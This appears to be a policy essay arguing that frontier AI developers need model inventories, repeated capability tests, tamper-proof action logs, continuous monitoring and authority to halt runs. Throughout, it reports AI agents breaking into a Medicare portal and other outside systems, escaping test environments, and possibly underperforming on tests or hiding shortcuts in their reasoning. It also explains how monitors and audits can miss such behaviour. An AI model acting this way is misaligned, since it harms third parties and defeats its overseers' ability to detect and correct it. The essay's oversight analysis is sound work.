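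Agencies leave GAO's recommendations open for years. Follow-up works when someone who reads the list of open recommendations can withhold money, a license or a contract, and nobody in the United States yet has that kind of power over AI developers' safety practices. Even so, a list of old, open findings would give Congress much better evidence than a company's assurance that it takes feedback seriously.

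### An inventory of models

Evaluators of a frontier developer also need to know which models it has. For its report on the four companies, METR received access to their most capable internal models at the time. Without a full list of a company's models, an evaluator has to trust the company to identify the most capable ones.

Federal inventories would be a poor template in one respect, because they leave out most research and development. At a developer, some of the worst risks may arise there. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development. A developer's inventory should therefore begin with training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* already divides its safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment,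 which would serve as the stages. Three invented entries show what it might record:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | In training | In internal use | Released |
| Built from | New training run | Model C, retrained to write code | An earlier model |
| Key date | Training began October 1 | Most staff got access November 3 | Public release August 20 |
| What it can reach | Closed test environment | Company code and computing cluster | Tools that customers connect |
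| Latest safety test | Checkpoint of November 15 | None since retraining | Before the November update |
| Responsible official | Head of training | Head of engineering | Head of product |

An auditor would look at Model B first, because it can change the company's own code and nobody has tested it since it was retrained. An inventory limited to publicly released models would leave it out. Its key date is the day it became available to most employees. According to Brinsa, METR used that date at Anthropic to place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

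What counts as one entry matters here, as it does in government. Developers train huge numbers of small experimental models, and listing each one would make the important ones hard to find. A workable rule would have the company list every training run above a set amount of computation, and every model of any size that can act on company systems or is available to people outside the team that built it. The company would keep a retired model's entry for as long as it keeps the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), since someone could run the model again.

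Companies will resist publishing an inventory of their models. They have a good case for withholding the full list, because it would show competitors what they are building. They could give the full inventory to the auditor and publish only the number of models at each stage and the longest time any model has been in internal use without an outside test. Federal agencies keep internal and public versions of their inventories for similar reasons.

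### Checking the developer's inventory for omissions

As with a government inventory, an auditor has to use sources other than the developer's own list to find models missing from it. Frontier developers have records of chip use that agencies lack, and these can help because training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips. In a 30-day month they provide 72 million chip-hours. The inventory and usage records explain 70 million: 40 million for listed training runs, 21 million for customers, 6 million for internal use, and 3 million for repairs and idle time. The other 2 million are unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the gap is large enough for

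2,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 35 times as many. The auditor could conclude that the gap doesn't come from training a new frontier model that month, but it could easily come from retraining an existing one, which takes far less computing and can still change how the model behaves. The company might also have mislabeled a run or rented chips elsewhere, so the auditor would need to inspect a sample of the jobs and the invoices from cloud providers.

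For smaller models, the auditor could search the company's storage for saved weights and compare the inventory with the logs of the internal service that staff use to access models. The auditor could also check accounts that belong to AI agents, since an agent that can change code needs permission from some system.

The auditor should also choose employees at random and ask which models they used last week. OpenAI's current terms would make this difficult. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But a company that knows who will be interviewed can prepare them, and an employee who knows that the company is watching may not mention a model that employees weren't supposed to use.

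## What frontier AI oversight must add

An auditor with a complete inventory of a developer's models would still not know what the models can do, or what they did last night. Government audit methods work best on systems that an organization has put to a known use and changes slowly, and whose records are reliable. Models at a frontier developer often don't fit that description, which leaves five gaps:

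| Gap | Why inventories, management reviews and periodic audits miss it | Missing instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Harm during training or internal use | The model is not yet anyone's use case | A safety case before each stage, and prompt notice to victims |
| Dangerous ability | Documents can't show what a model is able to do | Repeated ability tests |
| Misleading model records | Auditors treat records as evidence of what happened | Logs of actions that the model can't alter |
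| Rapid change | Findings describe models that the company has since replaced | Continuous monitoring, and audits triggered by incidents |
| Harm in progress | Auditors can only recommend | Someone with authority to stop the system |

### Harm before deployment

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Its task was to research medical spending, and it turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that it had found no evidence of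 access to patient-level records or personal information.

No government inventory would have listed this agent. Services Australia's *How we use Artificial Intelligence* covers the agency's own tools, such as one that checks uploaded documents for missing pages, but the agency had neither bought nor used OpenAI's agent. An audit of OpenAI's released products would also have missed it, because the incident happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). OpenAI's own rules covered this stage only partially. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies risk assessments to externally deployed models, but only "in some cases" to internal ones.

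The agent's activity left records, but OpenAI did not find and document the breach until August 12, up to 54 days after it happened, in a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI then waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later. New York's new law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A similar deadline for warning victims, counted from August 12, would have required OpenAI to send the email 26 days sooner. It would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to find the breach, which depended on how closely the company watched its own models.

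Other developers have had similar incidents. Meta disclosed in August that a model in development had hacked a third party's system, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). An outside testing company had misconfigured the test, which gave the model access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic has admitted its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR's Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents inside the four companies it studied "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR did not report finding such a deployment.

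OpenAI halted work four times in 2026 over risks like these:

| Date | What OpenAI paused or delayed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed July 20 | Internal access to a model trained for long tasks | New kinds of failure that its tests had not caught |
| Disclosed August 18 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models; its largest planned run stayed on hold | An incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and signs that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking |
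| Announced in late September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | On September 20, a research model got out of a restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot |
| Announced September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorized behavior |

The table draws on OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and its August post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), as well as TechSpot and Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Only the last of the four decisions concerned a public release, so a regulator who reviewed models only at release would have been too late for the other three.

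Aviation and nuclear power already use an instrument for this stage called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it treats full safety cases as an aspiration. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to explain why an agent with web access and few safeguards would not break into anything, and how staff would know if it did. A reviewer could then have seen that the company's monitoring at the time did not cover all runs in which models used tools.

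Written arguments can still be wrong. The September escape happened a month after OpenAI tightened its research environments. A safety case only documents good intentions unless an outsider reviews it before the run continues and it lists the observations that would prove it wrong.

### Tests of dangerous ability

A management review can confirm that a developer has a policy on dangerous abilities, but finding out whether a model has those abilities requires a test. Testers choose an ability that worries them, such as breaking into a well-defended network. They build tasks that require it in a sealed environment, give the model tools and several attempts, and compare its success rate with a threshold set in advance. The model passes if it doesn't show the ability.

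A current example is METR's time-horizon test, which measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. This ability matters for many kinds of misuse and for loss of control. METR estimates how long each task would take a person, has the model attempt it, and fits a curve to the results. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a January 2026 update raised the number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The tasks are mostly in software, where success is easy to check, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of work, such as laboratory work.

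A typical curve of this kind has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the time a person would need, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 16 hours and β is 1. The 80% horizon is then only four hours. A task that would take a person 160 hours is far beyond both horizons, yet the model would still succeed about 9% of the time. With ten independent attempts, it would have about a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can recognize success and try again doesn't need a reliable model.

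A single success on a task shows that a model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks it. Even if a model fails all 31 long tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence and treating the tasks as a random sample. The testers may also have used poor tools or too few attempts, and models can recognize tests and act differently in them. The result applies only to the version tested, and more training can change it. The July pause also shows that tests can leave something out, since OpenAI discovered the new failures only when its staff used the model.

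Testers can investigate whether a model is deliberately underperforming. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that this was unlikely. The review also caught many cases of cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading. These checks are better than relying on a score alone, but they depend partly on what the developer tells the evaluator and partly on whether the model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it reached its answers.

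Oversight should therefore treat a pass as temporary permission. A developer would repeat the tests after each major round of training, and outsiders would choose some of the tasks. The developer would also add safeguards before a result is certain, as OpenAI did on August 7 when it decided that Astra *may* have a critical level of hacking ability and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools.

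### When the model's records mislead

Audit findings depend on records of what happened. To check whether staff have falsified them, auditors compare documents from people with different interests. A language model's written reasoning is a new kind of record, useful to auditors because it often explains why the model took a step. But training could change what a model writes without changing what it does.

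Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from taking shortcuts but mistakenly penalizes it only for mentioning them in its reasoning. Before the penalty, the model takes shortcuts in 400 of 1,000 tasks and mentions them in 300. Afterward, it still takes shortcuts in 400 tasks but mentions them in only 100, so the number of tasks with unmentioned shortcuts rises from 100 to 300. An auditor who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would report a large improvement, even if every document in the file were genuine.

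According to Fortune (2026), research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe its motivations or goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company designed its training to minimize the chance that models learn to hide their intentions when they write out their reasoning.

Auditors lack a record of the model's actions that is made independently of the model. This record should cover network connections, commands, files changed and accounts used, and be stored where no agent can edit it. An auditor could then sample tasks, compare the model's account of each with the record, and use any disagreements to judge how far to trust the model's reasoning on other tasks. The developer should also have to tell auditors about any training that rewards or penalizes the reasoning itself, because reasoning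 from before and after such a change isn't comparable.

Evidence from outside the company can also help. TechSpot reports that Transluce found agents, apparently linked to OpenAI, trying to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no evidence that the attempt affected its systems. A developer that logs its agents' connections could check such a report quickly, and an auditor could check the developer's answer.

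### Audits that take longer than the models last

GAO took 23 months to audit AI at the IRS. METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed suggests how much could change at a developer in that time. The table converts the length of several reviews into months of progress at the earlier pace, using METR's central figure and the two others that its staff would not have found surprising:

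| Review | Length | At 1.3 times | At 2 times | At 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO on the IRS | 23 months | 30 months | 46 months | 69 months |
| VA inspectors' first warning about chatbots | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months |

The conversion is rough, because progress on well-specified tasks is not the same as growth in risk and the estimate itself is uncertain. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so an auditor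 who waited for public releases would have underestimated the company's pace.

Even a fast review can come after it would have been most useful. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that opinion on November 5, nearly four months later. Hiring more auditors might shorten the delay, but reviews should not be timed by the calendar.

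### Monitoring and triggered audits

Continuous monitoring means software examines a system's activity as it happens and alerts someone when it finds a problem. OpenAI's August design starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity for every token (piece of text) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the wider sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

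The stages are necessary because serious incidents are rare. Suppose a monitor examines a billion runs, of which 100 involve a serious intrusion. It catches 95 of them and wrongly flags one harmless run in 100,000. Even at these rates, staff would receive about 10,000 false alarms and 95 real ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be genuine. A second stage that removes most of the false alarms makes the rest worth reviewing, though it may also discard some real ones.

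An outside auditor can test the monitor without reading the alerts, by planting harmless imitations of a violation at unannounced times and recording how many produce an alert, and how soon. If the monitor catches all 60 in a random sample, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 5% of violations of that kind. New kinds of violation could still get past it. The auditor has to keep testing, because each change to the model or the monitor makes earlier results less relevant.

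A triggered audit starts when a specified event occurs. Suitable triggers include unauthorized access to an outside system, an alert that should have stopped a run but didn't, a score above an ability threshold, and training that altered the model's written reasoning. The rule has to name these events in advance, or the developer will decide after each incident whether it was serious enough to investigate. It also has to require the developer to preserve its logs. The Medicare breach led to a rapid review by Australian government agencies, but the review began only after the emails in September. If discovery of the breach had triggered an audit, investigators could have started on August 12.

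A company that doesn't look for incidents won't find any, so triggers depend on the monitor and on the auditor's tests of it.

### Authority to stop a system

In September, the research model that got out of its restricted environment set off an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and according to TechSpot the run continued for two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. If such a stop had worked when the person acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended in under 19 minutes instead of up to 168.

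Public auditors can only recommend, so they have no power of this kind. This limit makes sense because auditors who decide which systems may run would later have to audit their own decisions, and professional standards bar them from taking on management's responsibilities. Frontier oversight should keep that separation and give the power to someone else.

Who should be able to stop an AI system depends on how quickly the harm could occur. The Medicare intrusion seems to have taken no more than about an hour, so a government official could not have stopped it, and even OpenAI's August rules might have been too slow. They give staff 30 minutes after a top-priority alert to establish that it is a false alarm, and expect them to pause the activity if they can't. The rules are right to make pausing the default. Automatic systems and staff on duty have to handle emergencies, and an auditor can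 hold surprise drills to test whether they can stop the activity.

A regulator would be better placed than a company to decide whether a run may resume, or whether a model with a dangerous ability should stay paused for months. A company has reason to hesitate, since a delay sets it back while its competitors continue. OpenAI's voluntary pause is evidence that companies sometimes accept this setback, but OpenAI also decides for itself when to resume. A power to stop systems has to cover training and internal use, because approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would require, would not have covered the Medicare agent, which OpenAI had not released.

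The power to order a pause could also do damage. A regulator might halt safety research along with other work, or yield to political pressure to punish a particular company. A short pause on limited evidence is easier to justify than a long one, so the law could require stronger evidence as a pause continues. It could also let the developer appeal to a court.

### Would better ordinary audits achieve more?

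Someone who has read the audits of the IRS, the VA and Homeland Security could object that frontier AI is the wrong priority. Most people harmed by AI today are harmed by errors in ordinary, badly managed uses, such as a wrong refusal, a false match or an invented line in a medical note. Auditors already know how to find the causes, and agencies still can't produce complete AI inventories or test records. On this view, governments would prevent more harm by spending the same money on doing existing audits well.

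The 2026 incidents give this argument some support. The Medicare portal accepted instructions from the public internet without an account or password, a weakness that an ordinary security test might have found. A contractor misconfigured Meta's test. OpenAI's monitoring had gaps, and its warning to Australia went to a general inbox. These are failures of access control, contractor management and incident handling, which auditors have examined for decades. Observers also disagree about how unusual AI research has become. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating that research, notes that some observers see the use of AI there as a "mundane extension" of existing software.

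But good management would have to include much of what public auditors now lack. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and nobody had asked it to attack anything, so a reviewer who checked its stated purpose would have found nothing wrong. Staff also can't learn from an annual check of access controls that an agent is currently inside someone else's server. The objection is strongest for government agencies, where a complete inventory and basic testing would do more good than a monitor on every chatbot, and weaker for the few companies whose unreleased models can break into systems by themselves.

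Part of the dispute concerns rare disasters. Suppose ordinary failures cause 1,000 harms a year at $100,000 each, or $100 million. A 1% annual chance of a $50 billion disaster has an expected cost of $500 million, five times as much. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected cost is $50 million, and ordinary failures matter more. Past experience can't show which probability is right, because five years without a disaster would rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 45%.

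Studying near misses would be more informative. For every serious incident at the main developers, independent investigators could ask whether a control already in a published standard, and verifiable by an ordinary audit, would have prevented it. They should settle the list of controls before reading the cases, because almost any accident looks preventable afterward. The case for better conventional audits would be strong if ordinary controls would have stopped 35 of 40 incidents, including the worst ones, but weak if the worst incidents happened at companies where those controls were working.

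To compare the two approaches directly, a developer could randomly assign some research teams a thorough conventional audit and others continuous monitoring at the same cost. It could then plant the same simulated violations in both groups and count how many each approach detected, and how fast. Evaluators could also record how often a model showed an ability in use after a test had found that it lacked it. Annual tests might be enough if this almost never happened, but if it happened with one model in ten, a developer that relied on them would regularly be wrong about what its models could do.
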